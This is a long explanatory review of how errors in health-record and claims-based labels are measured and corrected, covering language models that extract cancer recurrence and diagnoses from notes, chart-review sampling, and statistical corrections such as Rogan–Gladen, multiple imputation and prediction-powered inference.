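Yang and colleagues write that RELEAP outperformed every baseline, but the simplest of its three components scored slightly higher on its own. RELEAP did improve more smoothly from round to round. The reduction in labeling was also modest, since 63,000 patients are about a third of those available for training. Nobody read these patients' charts, and the "better" labels instead combined patients' own reports with what a language model had found in their notes. The study therefore simulated chart review, using a reference standard that has errors of its own.

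Optimising for the later model can leave label errors uncorrected. Suppose that many patients smoked briefly decades ago, that the codes miss this, and that their risk of lung cancer is now the same as a non-smoker's. Correcting their labels would make the smoking data more accurate but the lung cancer predictions worse, so the program would learn to avoid these patients. Anyone who later used the labels to count people who had ever smoked would undercount them.

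The lung cancer outcome was itself a label, based on two codes within 60 days, so the program could also favour corrections that predict who receives those codes. Its reported score came from the same patients whose results guided it, so the score is probably somewhat too high.

Charts chosen by active learning are a poor sample for measuring accuracy, because they over-represent patients who are hard to classify. A team still needs a separate random sample, or has to record each patient's chance of selection and use it to reweight the results.

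### Software that reads the notes

Software that reads clinical notes could have detected the suspicion about Doreen Pike's spine on 3 March, when her bill listed only back pain.

The Manitoba study *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* trained three language models to recognise whether a doctor's note reported that a stage 4 cancer had progressed. These were small models of an older type, which need thousands of labelled examples. Two research assistants labelled each note and a third person settled disagreements. The team tuned the models on about 24,000 notes for each cancer and tested them on patients diagnosed later. One of the better models, Clinical-BigBird, had these results in its simplest version:

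| | Test patients | Test notes | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 140 | 4,486 | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| Colorectal cancer | 225 | 6,405 | 78.5% | 81.6% |

People who read only the notes that a model flagged could skip at least 84% of all the notes. The team also checked whether using the models would change a research result, the rate of progression in patients aged 65 or over relative to younger ones. For breast cancer, chart review gave a hazard ratio of 0.62. The four best models gave 0.64 to 0.79 when they worked alone, and 0.60 to 0.62 when people checked the flagged notes, assuming the checkers caught every false alarm.

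The models depended heavily on the word "progression". Deleting an early mention of it from one note cut the predicted probability from over 99% to under 1%. Another note described a patient whose breast cancer had worsened and who had entered palliative care, yet the model gave it a probability of only 4%. The models could perform much worse at a hospital whose doctors use other words.

Larger language models can follow written instructions, called a prompt, without labelled examples. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from mid-2025, on 2,065 patients who had had lung surgery. The model reads each note separately, labels it as showing a recurrence, a suspected recurrence or neither, and copies out the supporting words. The software then groups these findings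 by month, and the model reads the whole timeline to resolve contradictions. In Doreen's case, it might label early March as a suspected recurrence and the biopsy later that month as a recurrence.

The team compared the results with hospital cancer registries. Among the 398 patients it studied in detail, the F1 score for identifying recurrence was 72.9%. The team then reviewed 134 apparent false positives, with a radiologist examining the plausible ones, and concluded that 64 (47.8%) were real recurrences that the registries had missed or recorded wrongly. Correcting these registry errors raised F1 to 84.6%. Sensitivity was then 95.3% and specificity 85.9%, which implies a PPV of about 76%.

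The registry errors are an important finding, but the corrected score is probably too high. The radiologist reviewed images only for patients in whom the model had reported a recurrence, so nobody would have noticed a recurrence that both the model and the registry missed. The average dating error of 0.67 months in the full cohort also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it includes only recurrences that the model dated to within four months of the registry's date.

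Registries can also lack data on metastasis. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that this entry was missing or unknown for 54% of 1,260 patients. Among the 579 patients with usable entries, MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, reached an F1 of 0.80 for metastasis around the time of diagnosis. Its F1 was 1.0 in a second group of 22 patients, but all 22 had metastases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

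#### How do language models compare with people and codes?

Some results suggest that language models match trained reviewers. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) is by researchers at Flatiron Health, a company that sells cancer data. Their system, based on a version of Anthropic's Claude, gave almost the same progression-free survival as human reviewers in 14 types of cancer, according to Clinical Research News (*LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy*, 2025). But early and late errors can cancel out in a survival estimate, so this doesn't show that the system dated each patient's progression correctly.

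*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a more detailed test, compared a language model's answers to 4,214 registry questions with the consensus of two experienced reviewers. The model matched the consensus exactly on 87% of questions, while the reviewers had agreed with each other on about 98%. The model did much better on questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a certain event than on those that required clinical interpretation, which is often needed to decide whether a cancer has returned.

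In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, pairs of clinicians who read full charts agreed on whether a patient had a disease in only 76.3% of cases. When they read a short, standard summary of the coded data instead, they agreed in 91.2% of cases and worked twice as fast. However, they were hardly more accurate, matching the reference standard in 88.1% of cases with the summary and 86.9% with the chart. This implies that some of the extra agreement came from both clinicians making the same mistake.

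Compared with codes, a language model can find many more diagnoses. *Augmenting Structured Diagnoses through Effective Use of Pre-trained Large Language Models* tested GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, on the notes of patients aged up to 21. Experts reviewed 130 notes. Counting a match if the broad category of diagnosis was right, the results were:

| Source of the diagnoses | Sensitivity | PPV |
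|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS reading the note | 62% | 92% |
| Codes from the same visit | 43% | 94% |

The model still missed over a third of the diagnoses, though the experts more often rated the ones it missed as less important or less certain. OHDSI, an international network for research on health data, featured a similar comparison, *Evaluating Large Language model against Structured EHR Diagnoses*, at its 2026 symposium.

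A model that raises too many false alarms can still save work if people check the cases it flags. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, to look for infections after surgery. The model found every infection, but its specificity was only 69.4%. Using it as a first filter would have cut manual screening by 66%.

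### Language models that read only claims

Most insurers' databases contain no notes, so Schuemie and colleagues gave language models a summary of each patient's coded data, including insurance claims. GPT-4, now several generations old, performed best. It was about as accurate as human reviewers on 80 hospital patients whose disease status clinicians had established from full charts. For the claims patients, the reference standard was the majority vote of clinicians who had read the same summaries. The comparison on claims patients therefore shows that GPT-4 interpreted the claims much as clinicians did, but not whether the claims were right.

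The team then had GPT-4 judge 25,000 people with any sign of rheumatoid arthritis, for about $900 instead of an estimated $2.5 million. It accepted 360 as true cases. The team used these to estimate that a standard algorithm had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a PPV of 56.5%.

Those estimates depend on GPT-4 making almost no errors. If it wrongly identified one in 200 people without the disease as cases, about a third of its 360 cases would be false. The tests included at most 25 patients per disease, far too few to rule out that error rate. The estimate of sensitivity would also leave out people whose disease left no trace in the records, as happens with PheValuator, which uses a statistical model in place of the reviewer.

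Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, had a stronger reference standard. Interstitial lung disease is a dangerous side effect of some cancer drugs. Two lung specialists judged 309 cancer patients who had a code for it, and the team compared 12 open language models with 20 published claims algorithms:

| Method | Data | Patients labelled | PPV |
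|---|---|---|---|
| Published algorithm with the highest PPV | Claims | 4.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claims | 15.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Notes | 49.2% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Claims and notes | 24.3% | 100% |

With claims alone, the model labelled about three times as many patients as the best algorithm at a similar PPV. This is the most promising result for insurers' databases, because the method needs no notes once someone has validated it. But the result rests on about 44 correct labels out of 49, and the team highlighted the best of many combinations of model and data. Every patient already had a code for the disease, so the study can't show how many cases the codes missed.

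Larghero and colleagues also projected how labeling errors would affect a drug safety study with a true odds ratio of 3.0. The estimated odds ratio would be 1.07 with one widely applicable claims algorithm and 2.67 with the model that uses claims and notes. The 2.67 estimate depends on the model's PPV of 100%, which was measured in about 75 patients and could be as low as 95%.

### Missing notes and missing facts

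Researchers can't obtain notes for most insured patients, but they can link claims to one hospital system's records and check the labels there. In *Validation of Treatment Discontinuation in Claims Data*, Yang, Ngan and colleagues (2025) linked Medicare pharmacy claims to patient records at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, to test rules that infer when a patient has stopped taking a drug. They used software to help review the notes. Such a check measures accuracy in the linked patients, whose doctors may write and bill differently from doctors elsewhere. Researchers can use the result to adjust estimates for everyone else, but this doesn't correct the other patients' labels.

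A note also contains only what a clinician chose to write down. Hoelzle and colleagues' system missed 39 recurrences, 16 of which were not documented in the notes it read. The team had already excluded the few patients with no note on or after the recurrence date, whose recurrences no reader of the notes could have found.

Some tests hide this problem. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared several models on facts about stroke patients, but counted a case only if one model, Llama 3.3, had found enough text to give a valid answer. Suppose the notes lack the answer for 20 of 100 patients and a model is right about 76 of the other 80. This method would put its accuracy at 95%, but a researcher who needed the fact for all 100 patients would have it right for only 76.

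### Prompts need validation too

A model that needs no training examples still needs a prompt, and researchers usually improve the prompt by looking at its mistakes. Those patients are then tuning data. Schuemie and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on 358 deliberately difficult patients show how much the wording can matter:

| Instructions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% |
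| Also discuss the evidence and write a summary | 97.5% | 19.4% |
| Also remember that a diagnosis code alone is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Also follow rules for handling uncertainty | 86.8% | 83.9% |

They correctly tested the last version on patients they had not used to develop it. Hoelzle and colleagues were less strict. They developed their prompts on 37 patients, 31 of whom were also among the 398 they later used for testing. They also chose the four-month window for counting a date as correct partly because it gave the highest score in those 398. The overlap is small and the results in all 2,065 patients were similar, so the scores are probably inflated only slightly, but the 31 patients should have been left out of the test.

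The reference standard can also become tied to the model. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* reports that a model agreed with clinicians on 97.33% of recurrence labels from CT reports. The clinicians had refined those labels over several rounds of review in the same project, so the figure measures agreement with that team's standard, not whether the patients' cancer had returned.

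Most of these studies tested models that were at least a generation old by late 2026, and newer models may well read notes more accurately. But switching models can change the labels even if the prompt stays the same, so a team that upgrades has to measure accuracy again. It can reuse its reviewed charts for that, as long as it hasn't used them to choose the new model or rewrite the prompt.

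## Can the errors be corrected statistically?

Chart review corrects labels only for the patients whose charts someone reads. A statistical correction leaves the labels as they are and adjusts the result, such as a disease rate or a hazard ratio, for the errors the labels probably contain. Researchers need to know how often the algorithm errs in their own patients, but they often have to guess that figure or take it from another study.

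### Working back to the true rate

A researcher who knows an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity can predict the observed rate from the true one. Rearranging that formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false labels that would appear if nobody had the disease, and the denominator scales up what remains to allow for missed cases.

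*Identifying Breast Cancer Recurrence in Administrative Data* offers a good test. Its Ontario team looked for a "second breast cancer event", meaning a recurrence or a new breast tumour, in hospital, treatment and public drug-plan records. The algorithm labels a woman if, more than six months after diagnosis, she has surgery, drug treatment or radiotherapy that suggests such an event, or dies of breast cancer. Reviewers read the charts of 2,245 women at two cancer centres. The algorithm labelled 16.5% of them, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94%, so the corrected rate is:

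(0.165 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.79 = 13.3%

The charts showed 13.0%, and the formula gives exactly that with unrounded figures. But the sensitivity and specificity come from the same 2,245 women, so the formula only reverses the arithmetic that produced them, and the match is not evidence that the correction works.

A team without charts would have to borrow these figures from another study. If it borrowed a specificity of 97% instead of 94%, the corrected rate would be 16.5%, the same as the uncorrected one. Both specificities are ordinary for a recurrence algorithm, and here each percentage point of specificity changes the corrected rate by about one percentage point.

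Accuracy figures borrowed from other studies are often unsuitable. Hamm, Marrie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misclassification bias in chronic disease case ascertainment algorithms* that researchers often validate algorithms in clinical groups, whose disease rates and use of care differ from those of the general population. The original figures may also be wrong, since Campbell and colleagues rated the reference standard as having a high risk of bias in 125 of the 280 validation studies they reviewed.

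The Ontario figures don't even transfer well to the rest of Ontario. Among all 30,254 women with stage I to III cancer in the province's cohort, the algorithm labelled 12.3%, which the formula corrects to 7.7%. For stage I alone, it labelled 5.6%, and the corrected rate is below zero. The reviewers had chosen similar numbers of women from each stage, so a third of the reviewed women had stage III cancer, compared with 15% of the cohort. Specificity is probably lower in stage III, where treatment is longer and more complicated, so correcting the stage I rate with the pooled figure subtracts more false labels than the stage I group contains.

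Hamm and colleagues reapplied a model every year to each person's insurance claims and hospital records in Manitoba, so that someone wrongly labelled one year could lose the label later. This corrected only 22–33% of the false labels for multiple sclerosis. The estimated number of people with multiple sclerosis grew more slowly than under Canada's standard algorithm, but the trend for diabetes in children did not differ significantly. The study compared the trends from two algorithms with each other, so it doesn't show which trend was right.

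### Trying a range of error rates

If the error rates are uncertain, researchers can repeat the correction with many plausible values. This is called quantitative bias analysis. For the observed rate of 16.5% in Ontario, it might look like this:

| | Specificity 92% | Specificity 94% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 75% | 12.7% | 15.2% | 18.8% |
| Sensitivity 85% | 11.0% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
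| Sensitivity 95% | 9.8% | 11.8% | 14.7% |

The usual confidence interval for the observed rate runs only from 15.0% to 18.1%, so reporting it alone would greatly understate the uncertainty. In the probabilistic version, a computer draws thousands of pairs of error rates from a chosen distribution and calculates the spread of the corrected results.

The spread of corrected estimates is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of error rates. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* ran 20,000 such corrections for patients whose records contained a stress diagnosis. It assumed that between 75% and 95% of stressed patients had the code and that no patient had it wrongly. Under those assumptions, the only possible labelling error is that some of the comparison patients were also stressed, which makes the two groups look more alike. Each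 of the 20,000 corrections could therefore only move the estimate further from "no effect".

*The mediating pathways of frailty on healthcare costs and length of stay* used three scenarios for frailty codes, with sensitivities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and called them mild, moderate and severe misclassification. These scenarios were chosen because frailty codes generally have low sensitivity and high specificity. If the codes at those hospitals found only 30% of frail patients, misclassification would be worse than even the "severe" scenario assumed.

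Published validation studies are a better source of error rates than guesses, but they may not be precise enough for a rare disease. *Studies Based on Health Administrative Data Regarding Rare Outcomes* (Malham, Benchimol and colleagues, 2026) uses published validation figures to re-examine studies of cancer risk in people who developed inflammatory bowel disease as children. It concludes that those studies significantly underestimate the risk, and stresses the importance of specificity.

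A small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected result. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a bowel disease that doubles the risk of cancer, and that an algorithm finds 90% of them with a specificity of 99.9%. In a million people, it labels 900 who have the disease and 999 who don't, so the labelled group appears to have only 1.47 times the normal risk. A researcher who knew the specificity could recover the true ratio of 2.0, but assuming 99.95% would give 1.6, and assuming 99.85% would give 3.3. A validation study would have to check many thousands of people without the disease to tell these specificities apart.

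Some corrections use no validation data. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* corrected diabetes labels in young adults' health records by assuming that the labels were right for patients whose records contained enough information. The paper warns that this may have selected sicker people and so introduced a new bias. That could explain why the methods that relied on the assumption found a stronger link between asthma and diabetes than another correction did.

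Bias analysis is easier to interpret when researchers calculate how large the errors would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Readers can then judge whether errors of that size are likely.

### Learning the errors from a checked sample

Researchers can avoid most of the guessing about label errors by checking a random sample of the study's own patients. They read the charts of a few hundred patients, measure how the labels compare with the true diagnoses, and use the results to correct for errors among the rest.

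Multiple imputation corrects for label errors by filling in the missing chart results. A model fitted to the patients whose charts were checked estimates how likely an event is, given a patient's label and other facts. The computer uses these probabilities to draw a "true" status for each unchecked patient, repeats this perhaps 20 times, analyses each completed dataset and combines the results. Variation between the datasets widens the confidence interval to reflect uncertainty about the unchecked patients' real status.

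The choice of model matters. The published Ontario counts allow three different corrections for the women with stage I to III cancer:

| Method | What it assumes is the same in reviewed women and the whole cohort | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 12.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 7.7% |
| Imputation from the label alone | PPV and NPV | 10.3% |
| Reweighting the chart results by stage | The true rate within each stage | 9.6% |

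The last estimate is the most credible because the team chose its charts by stage. Adding stage to the imputation model would bring the second-to-last estimate close to it. But the reviewed women all came from two specialist centres. The team also dropped 1,013 of the 3,258 women it had selected, mostly because their charts were missing or incomplete. The algorithm had labelled a larger share of these women than of those kept, so the true rate could be higher than 9.6%.

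Likelihood methods use the same information in a formula that calculates a patient's chance of having the label from the patient's true risk and the algorithm's error rates. They then find the values that make the observed labels most probable. In effect, this applies a Rogan–Gladen correction to every type of patient at once. The simplest version assumes that the error rates are the same for all types.

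Liu and colleagues extended the idea to biobank data in which chart reviewers also make mistakes. Their method assumes that, among patients with the same true disease status, errors in the codes and chart reviews are unrelated to the patients' genes. This is reasonable because a doctor who codes diabetes rarely knows the patient's genotype. The same assumption would be much less reasonable for age, income or a drug that doctors monitor closely, because these can affect who gets a code even among equally ill patients. In a study of genetic risk for type 2 diabetes, the method outperformed earlier ones.

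### Prediction-powered inference

A newer family of methods doesn't need a correct model of the errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average in two parts:

estimate = average label over everyone + average of (truth − label) in the checked sample

Suppose an algorithm labels 12% of 100,000 women as having a recurrence, and a team reads 1,000 of their charts, chosen at random. The team finds 80 correct labels, 40 false ones and 15 missed recurrences. In this sample, the algorithm overstates the recurrence rate by (40 − 15) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the women is 12% − 2.5% = 9.5%.

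The charts alone would also give 9.5%, because 95 of the 1,000 women had a recurrence, but the labels make the estimate more precise. If the sample had by chance included too many women with a recurrence, it would probably also have included too many labelled women. The method can correct for this because the share of labelled women in the whole group is known. The 95% confidence interval is about ±1.5 percentage points with the labels and ±1.8 with the charts alone. Without the labels, the team would have had to read about 550 more charts to get the same precision. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator.

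Using bad labels can make the result less precise than ignoring them. If the algorithm had found only 35 of the 95 recurrences and added 85 false ones, the interval would widen to 2.4 points on either side. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the labels less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the best weight would be about 0.22 instead of 1, and the interval would be only about 3% narrower than with charts alone.

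The method depends on checking a random sample of charts. Suppose the team instead reads 1,000 charts at a specialist centre whose careful coding produces only 15 false labels and 15 missed recurrences. These errors cancel out, so the estimate stays at 12%, with an interval from 10.9% to 13.1%. The true rate of 9.5% is well below that interval. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the chance of being checked depends on a patient's unknown true status, every method they compared is biased, including an analysis of the checked cases alone.

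Researchers can give patients different chances of being selected for chart review, as long as they know those chances and weight the results accordingly. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) starts from a simple design in which reviewers read the charts of every labelled patient and a random sample of the others. It assumes that reviewers can obtain every selected chart and judge it correctly, which the Ontario team could not do.

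Researchers often rely on tests that doctors ordered for medical reasons, so the tested patients are not a random sample. According to *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026), a method that models why doctors ordered the tests can still give valid results, but only under extra conditions.

If a team trains its algorithm on the same charts it uses for the correction, the errors look smaller than they are. When Song and colleagues did this with data on house prices, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method for teams with too few charts to set some aside for training. The method rotates the checked data between training the model and measuring its errors, as in cross-validation. This gave more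 precise results than permanently reserving some of the data for training.

### Correcting event dates

Events dated too early or too late need a different correction, because adjusting the number of events doesn't fix their dates. Ackerman and colleagues used two methods on the health records of myeloma patients, with the results described earlier. One shifts the survival curve using the share of progressions that doctors detect, the rate of false detections and the rate of late detections. The other fits a smooth curve and adjusts its scale and shape.

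The team had no patients with both trial-quality and routine dates, so it used simulation to estimate the error rates for the correction. It generated artificial survival times to match a published trial, made some of them earlier or later based on clinicians' opinions, and compared the altered times with the originals.

Both methods shortened the median survival time, which follows from the assumption that late detection is more common than false alarms. One of them also expanded the interval for the median from 16 months wide to about 45 months wide. Part of this increase is justified, because the original interval ignored uncertainty about the dates.

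Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, had a much better test, because reviewers had read the charts of all 1,026 patients. The patients, at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, were taking cancer drugs that activate the immune system. The question was whether those who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to suffer immune side effects. The diagnosis codes in their hospital records were poor:

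| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Immune side effect | 85.1% | 33.3% |
| Existing autoimmune disease | 26.3% | 97.8% |

With codes alone, patients with an autoimmune disease appeared to have 1.53 times the rate of side effects (95% interval 1.12 to 2.09). The full chart review gave a ratio of 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), so there was no clear difference.

Xie and colleagues then hid most of the chart results and tried to recover the hazard ratio without them. Their method divides follow-up into 30-day periods and estimates the hazard ratio from the checked patients' charts. It also calculates the ratio from codes, once in the checked patients and once in the others. If the two code-based ratios differ, the checked patients are probably unusual by chance, and the method adjusts the chart-based estimate to compensate.

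Over 100 repetitions, the average corrected estimate was close to the one from the full review. But with 15% of patients fully checked, the interval for autoimmune disease was only 6% narrower than with the charts alone, about the same gain as checking 20 more charts. A sample of that size would include only about 12 patients with an autoimmune disease. If precision depends on sample size in the usual way, the corrected interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.1. The correction removes the false finding, but an interval that wide is compatible with autoimmune disease either halving or doubling the rate of side effects.

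The method did better for one type of cancer drug, where the interval was 23% narrower. In simulations with few checked patients, its 95% intervals contained the true value in as few as 91% of runs. The test conditions were also partly favourable, because the team chose whose charts to reveal by age, sex and drug type, then used the same three facts to weight the results. A real team may not know why some charts are missing. Xie and colleagues compared their method only with using codes alone and using charts alone, so the study does not show whether multiple imputation would have worked as well.

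### Training models on labels with errors

The same arithmetic can correct the training of a predictive model. Suppose that 100 similar patients have a disease, 40 of them lack the code for it, and nobody without the disease has the code. Ordinary training treats the 100 patients as 60 cases and 40 non-cases. A noise-corrected method counts each coded patient as 1.67 cases and minus 0.67 non-cases, so the 60 coded patients add up to 100 cases and minus 40 non-cases. The minus 40 cancels out the 40 uncoded patients, who were counted as non-cases, and the model learns as if all 100 had been labelled correctly.

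Nagaraj and colleagues tested such a method on five sets of clinical data. They deliberately relabelled some of the true cases as non-cases, trained logistic regression models, and measured how many patients the models misclassified according to the original labels:

| Dataset | 5% of cases mislabelled: ignored | 5%: corrected | 40% of cases mislabelled: ignored | 40%: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
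| Shock, first database | 24.4% | 23.5% | 41.0% | 24.3% |
| Shock, second database | 20.8% | 20.2% | 34.9% | 20.1% |
| Lung cancer | 31.7% | 30.8% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| Death in intensive care | 19.5% | 19.0% | 33.2% | 19.4% |
| Seriously ill hospital patients | 33.1% | **33.7%** | 44.2% | 33.9% |

The correction removed almost all the damage when 40% of cases were mislabelled. When 5% were mislabelled, it helped only slightly, and in one dataset it made the model worse. For one patient in five at the 40% error rate, a developer would have misjudged whether the model was right, with or without the correction.

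These conditions were close to ideal. Nagaraj and colleagues knew the exact error rate because they had created the errors, and they chose the mislabelled cases at random. About half of the patients in each dataset were cases, a far higher share than for most diseases in insurance claims. Real coding errors follow patterns. In the UK Biobank study by Jeong and colleagues, correcting for such a pattern often helped but never clearly beat training directly on blood tests. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten methods for handling label errors on medical images and found that performance fell substantially with frequent or real-world errors.

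Training labels sometimes need little correction. Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, studied 37,651 pregnancy records at a Dublin hospital. They compared the gestational diabetes diagnoses in the health records with a list kept by the diabetes team, who added each patient after a laboratory confirmed the diagnosis. The health records missed 14.3% of the cases on the list and included 771 that were not on it.

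The team trained one model on the health record's labels and another on labels that both sources supported. When the test labels were clean, both models had an AUROC of 0.817, and their average precision, which summarises PPV across all possible cut-offs, was 0.451 and 0.450. When the second model was tested against the health record's labels instead, its average precision appeared to fall to 0.395, probably mostly because of errors in those labels.

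The clean data excluded every woman on whom the two sources disagreed. Some of those women may have been the hardest to classify, so 0.450 may be too optimistic. Even so, a team in this position that could check only some of its labels would have gained more from checking the test patients' labels than the training patients'.
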